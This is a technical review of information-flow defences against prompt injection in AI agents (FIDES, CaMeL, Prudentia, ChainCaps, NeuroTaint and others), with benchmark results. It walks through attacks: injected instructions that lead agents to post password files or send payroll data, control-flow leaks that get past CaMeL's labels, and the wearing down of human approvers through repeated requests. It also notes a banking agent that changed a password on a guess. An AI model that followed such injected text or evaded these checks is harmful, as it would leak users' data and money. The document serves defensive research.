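| Agent | Model | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
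|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, no rules | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary, no rules | o1 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary, with rules | o1 | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, with rules | o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, the rules cut the ordinary agent's completion rate with o1 from 84% to 44%. With FIDES, the rate under the same rules was 61%. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 84%, 42% and 50%. FIDES with the rules on therefore scored 23 percentage points below the ordinary agent without them when using o1, and 34 points below when using GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES with o1 comes within 6.3 percentage points of the ordinary agent, but both agents had the rules switched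 off in that comparison.

Much of the remaining loss comes from the tasks themselves. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contained. FIDES can in principle finish all such tasks without inspecting any data. They make up 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks, but only 56% in banking and 57% in Slack. With o1, FIDES already finished close to those shares in banking and Slack, so a better model alone would probably help little there. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but after reading the file the agent loses access to the tools it needs to follow them.

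In the travel tasks, the ordinary agent did better than FIDES even with the rules on. Many of those tasks need only tools that the rules still allow after an untrusted read, so the rules did little to hinder the ordinary agent. FIDES still had to work through variables, and GPT-4o sometimes mixed up their names and also made unnecessary calls that tainted the context.

One banking task succeeded for a poor reason. The user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the transaction amounts, but the descriptions were in hidden variables. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The rules permitted the change because the agent's context was still trusted.

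CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes the plan before any tool returns a result. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python, an interpreter runs the program, and a second model extracts values from untrusted text. Each value is labeled with its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks these labels when it calls a tool. Unlike the FIDES planner, CaMeL's planning model can't choose to read untrusted text and accept the loss of permissions. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's branches runs but can't add a new one, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that this rules out tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data, such as following the instructions in a file.

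### Wrong labels and false answers

The rules only work if the labels are right. FIDES treats the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted. If an attacker can edit the order file and it is still labeled trusted, the agent keeps all its permissions after reading it. Reader sets can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, although somebody may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a system might mark a document as trusted after a prompt-injection scanner has cleared it. That would restore useful permissions, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as the scanner.

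An attacker may also influence the agent through information that has no label of its own. In one of the Slack examples, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. The agent sees a list of hidden messages for each channel and picks the channel with the shortest list. Anyone who can post messages could change the agent's choice without tainting its context, because the labels cover the messages' contents but not their number.

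False text can also reach the user or a colleague through a variable. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent strongly recommend a particular hotel. FIDES labels the recommendation as untrusted but doesn't block it. Requiring trusted arguments everywhere would stop more of these attacks, but it would also prevent the agent from sending a summary of somebody's email.

Even a refused call can leak information. Dongol models a dual-LLM agent with labels and an attacker who can see refused calls. If the attacker also sees the arguments, they can learn about private notes that the second LLM has read. Showing only the refused tool's name is harmless in Dongol's model, so error messages and logs that outsiders can see should leave out the arguments.

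### Secrets revealed by the agent's choices

FIDES checks whether secret data goes into a message, but an agent can also reveal a secret through what it does next. For example, an agent might read a confidential bank balance and visit a public website only if the balance is above £10,000. The website's owner can learn something about the balance from the visit, even if the request contains no figures.

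Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their confidentiality proof covers only direct flows of data. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order, or from side channels such as timing. They argue that full protection would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read any secret could then make almost no calls with publicly visible effects.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that this gap matters most in software that can easily turn data into a choice of action, and that an attacker can make such leaks efficient. They add that FIDES's exception for yes-or-no answers would be hard to audit, since a reviewer looking at a single run can't tell a harmless answer from a leak. Costa and colleagues left that exception out of their experiment.

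The gap affects secrets more than payments. Once a planner inspects the supplier's email, it makes all its later decisions in an untrusted context, so the first rule blocks the payment even if the attacker influenced only the choice of tool. The second rule has no equivalent safeguard, because it checks only the data in the arguments.

Garby and colleagues found that tracking choices is difficult in practice. CaMeL does track them to some extent and blocks a program that sends an email directly inside a branch that depends on a secret. But a program can get round this with two variables. If the balance is high, the program changes the first variable, and this causes it to skip a line that would have changed the second. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when a line that changes it actually runs, so the second variable still counts as public and the program can use it to decide whether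 to send the email. (CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close leaks of this sort, according to Dongol, who did not model it.)

CaMeL also runs inside an ordinary loop that retries failed programs, and the labels don't cover the loop. Whether a rule blocked an attempt may reveal one bit of a secret. An attacker could recover the whole secret by repeating the attempt with different questions.

As an alternative, Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language that labels every value and tracks the decisions that led to each step. They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that secret inputs can't influence public results, except that whether a program finishes can leak a limited amount of information. The proof covers agents that write and run their own code.

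The researchers tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. With GPT-5.2, the agent finished 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL finished 18 with its policies on and 32 with them off. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent can do such tasks only because its planning model is allowed to mark some untrusted data as acceptable in advance. Removing this ability blocked the attack, but the agent finished fewer tasks.

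### Versions in Microsoft and GitHub software

FIDES is available as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. It first appeared in version 1.3.0, according to Microsoft's May 2026 release post, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. Microsoft's documentation lists support for Python only.

A developer labels the data that each tool returns and can mark a tool as not allowed to run in an untrusted context. The developer can also limit how confidential the data that a tool sends out can be. By default, the software hides untrusted results in variables. If a call breaks a rule, the software either blocks it or asks a person to approve it. A trial mode tracks labels without blocking anything, so a developer can estimate how many legitimate calls the rules would stop.

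Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. An attacker files a report that includes instructions to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. With hiding switched off, the model may follow the instructions and read the file. The context then becomes private, and the software stops the agent from posting the comment because the comment tool accepts only public data.

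The release post and the documentation give different defaults for a tool that the developer forgot to label. According to the release post, the tool's results count as trusted, so the agent would keep its permissions after reading hostile text in them. The documentation gives untrusted as the default, which is safer but could take away the agent's permissions unnecessarily. Developers can change this setting.

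Once untrusted text enters the context, the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the text. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or weaken over time. *APPA* (2026), a later research design, keeps the strict way of combining labels but checks each result before it enters the context. If the software blocks a call, it searches a list of permitted policy changes for a way to continue.

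Microsoft and GitHub have also added an experimental version of FIDES to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users have to switch it on, and it covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server. That server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds can't post publicly, but one that works only in public repositories or only in private ones can continue without interruption. This is close to Meta's Rule of Two, with software enforcing it during the session. The labels would not protect a company from a hostile instruction planted in a private repository.

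GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on repositories, instead removes untrusted content before the agent can read it. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* mentions FIDES as a similar approach, but the design is closer to Biba's strict policy. A maintainer sets a minimum trust level, and GitHub's software removes anything below it and logs the removal. An item's level depends on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has approved it or merged it into the main code. The agent keeps its permissions but may miss a genuine bug report from a newcomer. GitHub's system also tracks secret data but doesn't yet stop an agent from leaking it.

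## Prudentia: planning around lost permissions

FIDES stopped every attack in its AgentDojo test, but its agent finished fewer tasks than an ordinary one. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say that strict rules like those in FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30%, but argue that this figure comes from an uneven comparison. Most of the team work at Microsoft, and several developed FIDES. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that plans its work to lose fewer permissions and ask a person for help less often.

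### Unlimited approval

In the earlier tests, the software refused every call that broke a rule, and nobody could override it. The ordinary agent could pay, delete and send without restriction. In practice, many agents ask the user before some actions. GitHub Copilot Chat in the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools on its own but needs the user's approval for others. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that the tests compared protected agents working alone with unprotected agents that, in effect, had unlimited human approval.

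This objection is sound if the user would otherwise approve every action. It is weaker for a user who lets the agent run without approvals. That user gets the ordinary agent's full completion rate without interruptions, so the 30% is a real loss, which they accept in exchange for protection.

### Counting interventions

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that take human help into account. An intervention is one request to a person, either to approve a tool call that breaks a rule or to endorse some untrusted data. Suppose an agent attempts n tasks. Let S be the set of tasks it finishes correctly, and let v(i) be the number of interventions in task i. The first measure, HITL load (for "human in the loop"), adds up the interventions on finished tasks:

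HITL load = Σ v(i), over all tasks i in S.

The second is the task completion rate with at most k interventions per task:

TCR@k = (number of tasks in S with v(i) ≤ k) / n.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes on its own. With no limit on k, the measure is the ordinary task completion rate.

Take three invented tasks:

- The agent forwards three emails to a colleague and needs no interventions.
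- It follows the instructions in a file and finishes after three approvals.
- It tries to book a hotel, asks for approval five times and fails.

The HITL load is 0 + 3 = 3. TCR@0, TCR@1 and TCR@2 are all 1/3, because only the forwarding task finishes with so little help. TCR@3 is 2/3, and a higher limit doesn't raise it because the hotel task fails.

The five requests in the hotel task don't count towards the load because Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks. They reason that a user would soon see that the agent was making no progress and stop it. In most of their failed runs, the agent kept repeating calls that broke the rules. But a real user would have answered some of those requests before giving up. Leaving out failed tasks also makes an agent look better when it fails difficult ones. If the agent had failed the file task too, its load would have dropped from 3 to 0. TCR@k doesn't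 have this problem, since a failed task lowers the score at every k.

Nobody answered requests in the experiments. The researchers ran the agents without attacks, let the calls that broke a rule go ahead, and counted them.

### Planning before reading

Prudentia uses the same labels, hidden variables and checks as FIDES but changes the planner's instructions and tools. The FIDES planner isn't told the rules, so it may read a variable unnecessarily and lose permission to make a payment. In Prudentia, each tool's description states whether the tool needs a trusted context, and the planner tracks whether its context is still trusted.

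The planner's instructions require it to write a plan before it reads a hidden variable. In the plan, it must explain why it has to read the text itself, why the second model can't do the job, and which restricted calls will follow. Unless the planner intends to ask for an endorsement, it should make all the restricted calls it can before reading. An agent with several invoices to pay would therefore pay the ones it could before reading any text that would make it lose the payment tool. SRFD refused the read to force programs to finish their high-level writes first, whereas Prudentia leaves the order to the planner.

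No software checks whether the plan is good. A poor plan can waste interventions or cause the task to fail, but it can't get a restricted call past the check in an untrusted context.

The planner can read a variable with or without asking the user to endorse its text. If the user endorses it, the text counts as trusted and the agent keeps all its permissions. If the planner reads the text without endorsement, the planner's context becomes untrusted for the rest of the session, and every restricted call needs the user's approval. Prudentia then also reveals all the other variables, because hiding them would no longer preserve any permissions.

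If m restricted calls will follow the read, endorsement requires one user intervention and separate approvals require m. Prudentia instructs its planner to ask for endorsement if m is greater than 1. If no restricted calls will follow, endorsement would waste the user's time. If one will follow, either option requires one intervention, but approval is safer because the user can see the exact call.

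In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia's planner recorded that it would need no restricted tools, read the calendar entries and the email without endorsement, and finished with no interventions. But the rules treat an answer to the user as harmless, so a hostile calendar entry could have made the agent show the user a false password link.

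Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users release secret data in the same way, with one decision covering everything that follows. They decided against it because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user still approves each one separately.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a restricted call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten items after that one intervention. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls.

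An endorsement keeps every consequential action in A, the set of permissions that the session's state allows, whereas an approval lets one call through without enlarging A.

Now suppose an attacker has hidden an eleventh item in the email, telling the agent to send the payroll file to an outside address. If the user endorses the email without noticing this item, the agent can act on it with every permission that the untrusted label would have removed. The software won't ask again, because its rules let an agent with a trusted context send even secret data to anyone. If the user approved each call separately, they would see a request naming the payroll file and the address, and a mistaken approval would allow only that call.

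In the invoice task, reading the supplier's email could lead to two restricted calls, the payment and the confirmation. Prudentia's instructions would therefore favour endorsement, which would require the user to vouch for the whole email, even though the account number is the important thing to check. A request to approve the payment would show the user that number if it included the call's arguments.

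The agent might also leave the account number in a variable and pay without asking anyone, as FIDES could under the AgentDojo rules. The task would then count under TCR@0 as finished with full autonomy, even though the money went to whatever account was in the email.

### Results on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues compared Prudentia with three other agents. The basic agent has no labels and needs approval for every consequential action. The second is the basic agent with labels but no hidden variables, and it needs approval only when a call breaks a rule. The third is FIDES with approvals added. The table gives averages over five runs. The first three columns of figures are percentages of tasks finished, and the last is the HITL load across the whole benchmark.

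| Model | Agent | Any number of interventions | At most one | None | HITL load |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2 | 63.1 | 28.0 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Basic with labels | 72.2 | 66.6 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3 | 54.6 | 50.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4 | 58.4 | 42.5 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Basic | 62.5 | 54.4 | 24.3 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | Basic with labels | 62.5 | 58.8 | 35.5 | 32.4 |
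| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3 | 60.8 | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 69.8 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 70.1 | 62.9 | 32.8 | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | Basic with labels | 70.1 | 66.0 | 42.5 | 34.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 75.7 | 68.5 | 53.2 | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 73.2 | 70.3 | 59.4 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3 | 63.2 | 35.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic with labels | 72.3 | 66.2 | 43.4 | 40.4 |
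| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9 | 72.7 | 57.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0 | 79.5 | 72.7 | 7.3 |

With o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3% of tasks without help. Labels alone raised this to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1% and Prudentia to 59.1%, which was 3.4 percentage points below the basic agent with unlimited approvals. With GPT-5, Prudentia without help finished slightly more tasks than the basic agent with unlimited approvals (72.7% against 72.3%). On this benchmark, a capable model can work under the strict rules without a person and still finish as many tasks as an unprotected agent whose user approves everything.

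With o4-mini and unlimited interventions, Prudentia finished 73.2% of tasks and FIDES finished 75.7%, a gap well within the variation between runs. Prudentia needed about half as many interventions, 19.2 compared with 36.8. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about one intervention for every 11 finished tasks, while FIDES needed about one for every two. When limited to one intervention per task, Prudentia finished 79.5% of tasks, almost as many as with no limit.

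With GPT-4o, unlike the other three models, Prudentia finished fewer tasks on its own than FIDES did and needed three times as many interventions. Part of the difference in interventions may come from the tasks FIDES failed, which the load leaves out, but this can't explain Prudentia's lower TCR@0. GPT-4o was the only non-reasoning model of the four, and Kolluri and colleagues found that reasoning models cope better with hidden variables and rules.

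Planning also uses more computing. On banking tasks with o4-mini, Prudentia averaged 7.9 turns and FIDES averaged 3.4. Prudentia also read about six times as many input tokens (pieces of text a model processes) as FIDES, though most were repeated text that the provider could store and reuse cheaply. With GPT-4o, the average travel task cost 6.3 cents with Prudentia, 3.3 with FIDES and 1.1 with the labeled basic agent. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce these costs.

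### Tasks that depend on untrusted content

How much an agent loses under these rules depends mainly on whether it can choose its actions without reading untrusted text. The invoice task takes a fixed set of calls if the agent simply pays the amount in the order file. But if the agent has to withhold payment when the amounts differ, its decision to pay depends on the email.

For tasks that don't depend on untrusted content, Prudentia's TCR@0 was up to 25% higher than that of FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues attribute this to the plans, which stopped the agent from reading text unnecessarily. For tasks that do, Prudentia reduced the HITL load by up to 2.5 times, which they attribute to the choice between endorsement and approval.

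The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that operate a web browser. Its 84 test cases use simulated versions of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab, and the user's request is always to post a comment or upvote a post. Prudentia hid everything the sites' users had written and left the buttons and text boxes visible. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases, depending on the model, but did not always achieve the attacker's goal. No attack succeeded against Prudentia. It needed no interventions, whereas the basic agent needed an average of one to four approvals per task.

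Prudentia also finished more of the WASP tasks than the basic agent in all but one comparison, where they tied. With o4-mini on Reddit, Prudentia finished 63.9% and the basic agent finished 36.1%. The basic agent often got confused by the injected instructions, which never reached Prudentia's planner.

These tasks suit Prudentia unusually well. An agent can upvote a post or add a comment without knowing what the post says, so it can still do the task when the text is hidden. If the user asked it to upvote a post only if the advice in it was sound, something would have to read the post, and the result would decide whether the agent clicked the button. WASP therefore shows that hiding text works when the agent doesn't need it, but doesn't test tasks that depend on what the text says.

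AgentDojo has more tasks that depend on content, though how many depends on the definition. Costa and colleagues put over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks in this group. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan while it works. It introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this and also require the agent to follow at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. These tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

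CaMeL and other systems that rely on an initial plan finished far fewer of these tasks than an unprotected agent. Prudentia wasn't tested. Unlike CaMeL, it can read an instruction and change its plan, but it would need an endorsement or an approval whenever a restricted call followed, so its TCR@0 would probably be much lower on these tasks than on AgentDojo.

### When the person is wrong

The scores depend on a person approving every legitimate request, and the security claim depends on that person refusing every hostile one. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests can lead people to approve without thinking, and they leave the design of the approval prompts to future work. Microsoft suggests showing users where untrusted data came from. This might not help in the invoice task, because the hidden line is in an email from the real supplier.

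*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge such requests. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about requests like this, and half the requests were unsafe.

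With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. With the best interface, which showed the user's original restriction and explained where the file's contents came from, they still approved 24.2%. They also approved fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%. People who rarely see an attack may do worse, since on average half the requests these volunteers saw were attacks.

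Mistaken refusals also matter for TCR@k. If a user approves 91.7% of legitimate requests and judges each one independently, they will approve all ten calls in the to-do example only about 42% of the time. Real decisions wouldn't be independent, but each required approval is another chance for the task to fail. Hossain and colleagues asked people to judge single actions, so their figures don't show how well people would judge a whole email before endorsing it.

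People may be even worse at noticing an attack when nothing prompts them to look for one. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong.

Fewer approval requests could help people pay attention to the ones that remain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users turn approvals off because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. Of the 290 incident reports it examined, 80 involved automatic approval. But approvals also catch a model's ordinary mistakes, which a label check doesn't. Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels can replace human approval only as a protection against attacks.

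An attacker who controls the agent can also keep asking until the user gives in. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated a reviewer who at first catches 90% of harmful calls and catches fewer as requests pile up. With no other protection, a fully compromised model got a severe action approved in every run. Even when the reviewer never tired, the model succeeded in 92.6% of runs. These results depend on assumptions about the reviewer, but if each review has any fixed chance of a mistake, repeated requests make a harmful approval more likely.

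Prudentia is in a similar position once its context is untrusted, because the attacker then needs only a person's approval to make a restricted call. In the simulation, refusing all requests after the first reduced severe actions to 17.3% of runs, while a limit of four requests still allowed them in 73.2%. Kolluri and colleagues set no such limit in their tests, but their TCR@1 results suggest that allowing only one request would have lowered Prudentia's task completion rate with GPT-5 by about half a percentage point.

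## ChainCaps and NeuroTaint: restricting data instead of the session

Once Prudentia's planner has read untrusted text without an endorsement, every later restricted call in the session needs approval, even if it has nothing to do with that text. An alternative is to leave the agent's permissions alone and restrict only the data from the untrusted source, or only the helper agent that read it.

*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, compares the two approaches for an agent's memory. If one untrusted web excerpt taints everything the agent remembers from a session, every memory the excerpt influenced is marked, but most of the memory becomes unusable. Labeling each memory separately keeps more of it usable, but the system must correctly identify the sources of each memory. An attacker may write text that obscures those sources, and a memory could then be labeled as more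 trustworthy than it is.

### ChainCaps: a budget for each value

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure it calls permission laundering. For example, a user asks an agent for an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each of these calls, but together they send salary data out by email.

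ChainCaps gives each value a budget, the set of uses still open to that value. A use combines an operation with a scope, such as writing files in one folder or sending data to one website. When a tool makes a new value y from the values x₁ to xₖ, the budget of y is:

B(y) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

Pass(tool) is the largest budget that the tool's output may have. Before an action runs, ChainCaps finds the values that contributed to it and checks that each value's budget allows the action.

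Suppose the salary data may only appear on the user's screen, while public news may also go out over the web. If the summarizing tool adds no limit of its own, the budget of a summary made from both is:

{display} ∩ {display, send} = {display}.

The agent can show the summary to the user but can't send it. A budget works like a reader set in FIDES, except that it lists uses instead of people. Jiang and colleagues prove that no chain of tools can give a value a use that any of its sources lacked. The only exception is a signed token that permits one particular action once.

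A budget can hold more information than a simple ranking of secrecy. With ten possible uses, a system that gives each value a single label would need 1,024 labels to cover every combination, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

### The context has a budget too

ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy can detect which values go into a tool, but not which parts of the context the model used to write the call. ChainCaps therefore also keeps a budget for the whole context, narrows it whenever the model receives new data, and applies it to every later call.

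This brings back much of the session-wide restriction that the method was meant to avoid. Once the salary data is in the context, the agent can't send out even the public news. The context budget is A in the notation of the first section, and it shrinks with each restricted read, as in the low water-mark policy. ChainCaps is less restrictive than full demotion because a read removes only particular uses.

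ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult legitimate tasks. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%. The reset restores permissions, so it is safe only if the earlier text is also removed from the context. The same condition applies to Dongol's email-handling agent.

In their main test, Jiang and colleagues ran 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones three times with each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps and in at most 4.8% with it. The agents finished 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used shell commands, or scripts that the agent wrote first and ran later, where the proxy couldn't detect the data moving.

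The results also depend on the manifests, the files that describe what data each tool supplies and what it can do. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task when experts had written the manifests. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks, and the agents finished half the legitimate tasks. A company with hundreds of tools would have to describe every one correctly.

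Jiang and colleagues make no claim about influence that passes through the model undetected. The context budget protects against some of it because it limits every later call, whatever the reason for the call, but a reset removes that protection.

### A helper that loses its own permissions

*Language-Based Agent Control* restricts the helper agent that does the reading. ELBA is the system built to test this approach. Unlike the second model in FIDES, a helper in ELBA starts with the same tools as the main agent and loses access to some of them as it reads.

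An ELBA agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. A checker rejects any program whose type doesn't match what the developer allows. While an accepted program runs, an existing library called LIO keeps a label that records what the program has read. LIO blocks any action for which the label is too low.

A helper runs in an isolated block, so only its own label drops as it reads, and it returns its result in a sealed container. For example, a helper can read some messages and draft a reply. The main agent can choose the recipient and pass the sealed draft to the sending tool, which checks the labels. If the main agent opens the container, its label drops too.

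Restoration is simple here. The main agent has lost nothing unless it opens a container, and the helper's restrictions end when the helper does.

The researchers compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The table shows how many each system finished when there was no attack.

| Model | ELBA, no rules | ELBA, with rules | CaMeL, no rules | CaMeL, with rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
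| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

With the rules on, ELBA finished roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL but took about three times as long to run. It still finished six to eight fewer of the 21 tasks than it did without the rules. A helper that has to read a web page and then follow the page's instructions loses the permissions it needs, just as a FIDES planner does.

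None of AgentDojo's 105 Slack attacks succeeded against either system, even with the rules off, so these attacks couldn't test the rules. The researchers therefore simulated a model that always obeys injected instructions. Whenever a helper received one, they made it the helper's entire task. Between 15.5% and 42.2% of attacks succeeded without the rules, depending on the model, but none succeeded in 2,940 runs with the rules on. The agents finished 40% to 48% of the users' tasks in those runs, compared with 67% to 76% with the rules off.

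### Different rules for different arguments

A restriction can also apply to a single argument of a tool call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a website and email the summary to the boss. The website's content has to influence the body of the email but should not affect who receives it. A rule that applies to the whole call must either block this task or let the website's content determine the recipient.

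The PACT monitor gives each argument a role. Recipients, account numbers, file paths, commands and passwords must come from a trusted source, but the text of a message may come from any source.

Fan and colleagues tested PACT on AgentDojo with five models. With the three strongest, it stopped every attack and finished 38% to 46% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. An unprotected agent finished 46% to 60%.

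PACT made no mistakes in 17 constructed scenarios where the researchers gave it the true source of each argument. In real use, it must infer the source after the model has written the tool call. It looks for exact matches, applies some rules of thumb, and uses a language model for the rest. On 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time.

### Tracing influence through a model

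A monitor can follow how ordinary software copies data, but a language model can paraphrase a source until none of the original words remain, or change its plan because of a source without copying anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem, so for now a system has to combine the labels of all the inputs, as FIDES does. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) argues that no general procedure can decide whether a text influenced a model's later choices.

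A system can sometimes avoid the question by finding the messages that matter most to an answer and then generating the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model wrote it without the other messages in its context. Costa and colleagues mention this method, but FIDES doesn't use it.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that instead tries to reconstruct influence from the record of a finished run. It looks for untrusted sources that contributed to each sensitive action, such as sending an email or running code. It uses three kinds of evidence: meaning, cause and memory.

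Meaning matters when the model has reworded a source. In one example, hidden text on a web page tells the agent to include a confidential patient note in a memo and to rewrite it in polished language. NeuroTaint compares the source with the action in four steps:

1. It adds a random code to the source when the agent reads it, and looks for the code in the action.
2. It measures the longest sequence that the two texts share, as a fraction of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 usually counts as a match.
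3. It converts both texts to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. The usual threshold is a similarity of 0.60.
4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the source, because one hostile paragraph has little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.

If these comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for causation. Suppose an email about a new "policy" leads an agent to forward ordinary customer messages to an attacker. The forwarded messages contain none of the email's text. NeuroTaint replaces the email in the record with something neutral and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have forwarded the messages. It reports influence if the model predicts that the agent would not have.

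NeuroTaint saves the source's mark with any note the agent stores in memory. If the agent saves a confidential forecast and uses it in a report three days later, NeuroTaint can link the report to the forecast and then run the same comparisons.

### NeuroTaint's results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, an untrusted source influences a sensitive action. In the other half, the agent reads a source and takes an action that doesn't depend on it. The table shows how many cases NeuroTaint and a FIDES-style baseline reported as influence, overall and for some subgroups.

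| Type of scenario | Cases | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Influence, total | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Influence on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No influence, total | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| No influence, but the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.928. The baseline scored 0.522.

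The baseline mostly looks for a known path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, without examining what the text means. FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it would mark everything the model writes after an untrusted read. Within a single session, it would therefore catch paraphrases and changed plans, but it would also mark many of the harmless actions. The comparison therefore shows that paths are a poor guide to influence, but it doesn't show that FIDES would have allowed these attacks.

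NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 cases where the action only shared a topic with the source. It missed 13 cases, ten of which had lost the original wording through repeated rewording, notes from memory or something similar. An attacker who knew how NeuroTaint worked could cause this loss deliberately.

NeuroTaint works after the event, so it can't block an action. For example, a company could use it on Tuesday to discover that a supplier's email had caused Monday's payment. The money would already be gone, but the finding might help the company trace other payments or delete a poisoned note before the next session.

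### Measuring influence before an action

*CausalArmor* (2026) describes a check that runs before the agent takes a sensitive action. It removes each part of the context in turn and measures how much the model's support for the action falls. If an untrusted passage supports the action more than the user's request does, CausalArmor cleans that passage. On AgentDojo, it was as secure as more aggressive defences while preserving the agent's ability to finish tasks.

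However, strong influence from a source can be legitimate. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so the result of the lookup must influence the transfer.

The researchers rebuilt CausalArmor's score from its published description and tested it on 24 matched cases. When a legitimate tool supplied a value that the user had previously supplied, all 24 actions scored as more like attacks, although the actions were identical. On average, this harmless change changed the score more than replacing the authorized action with an unauthorized one. A threshold strict enough to flag no legitimate action caught 25% of the unauthorized actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with another.

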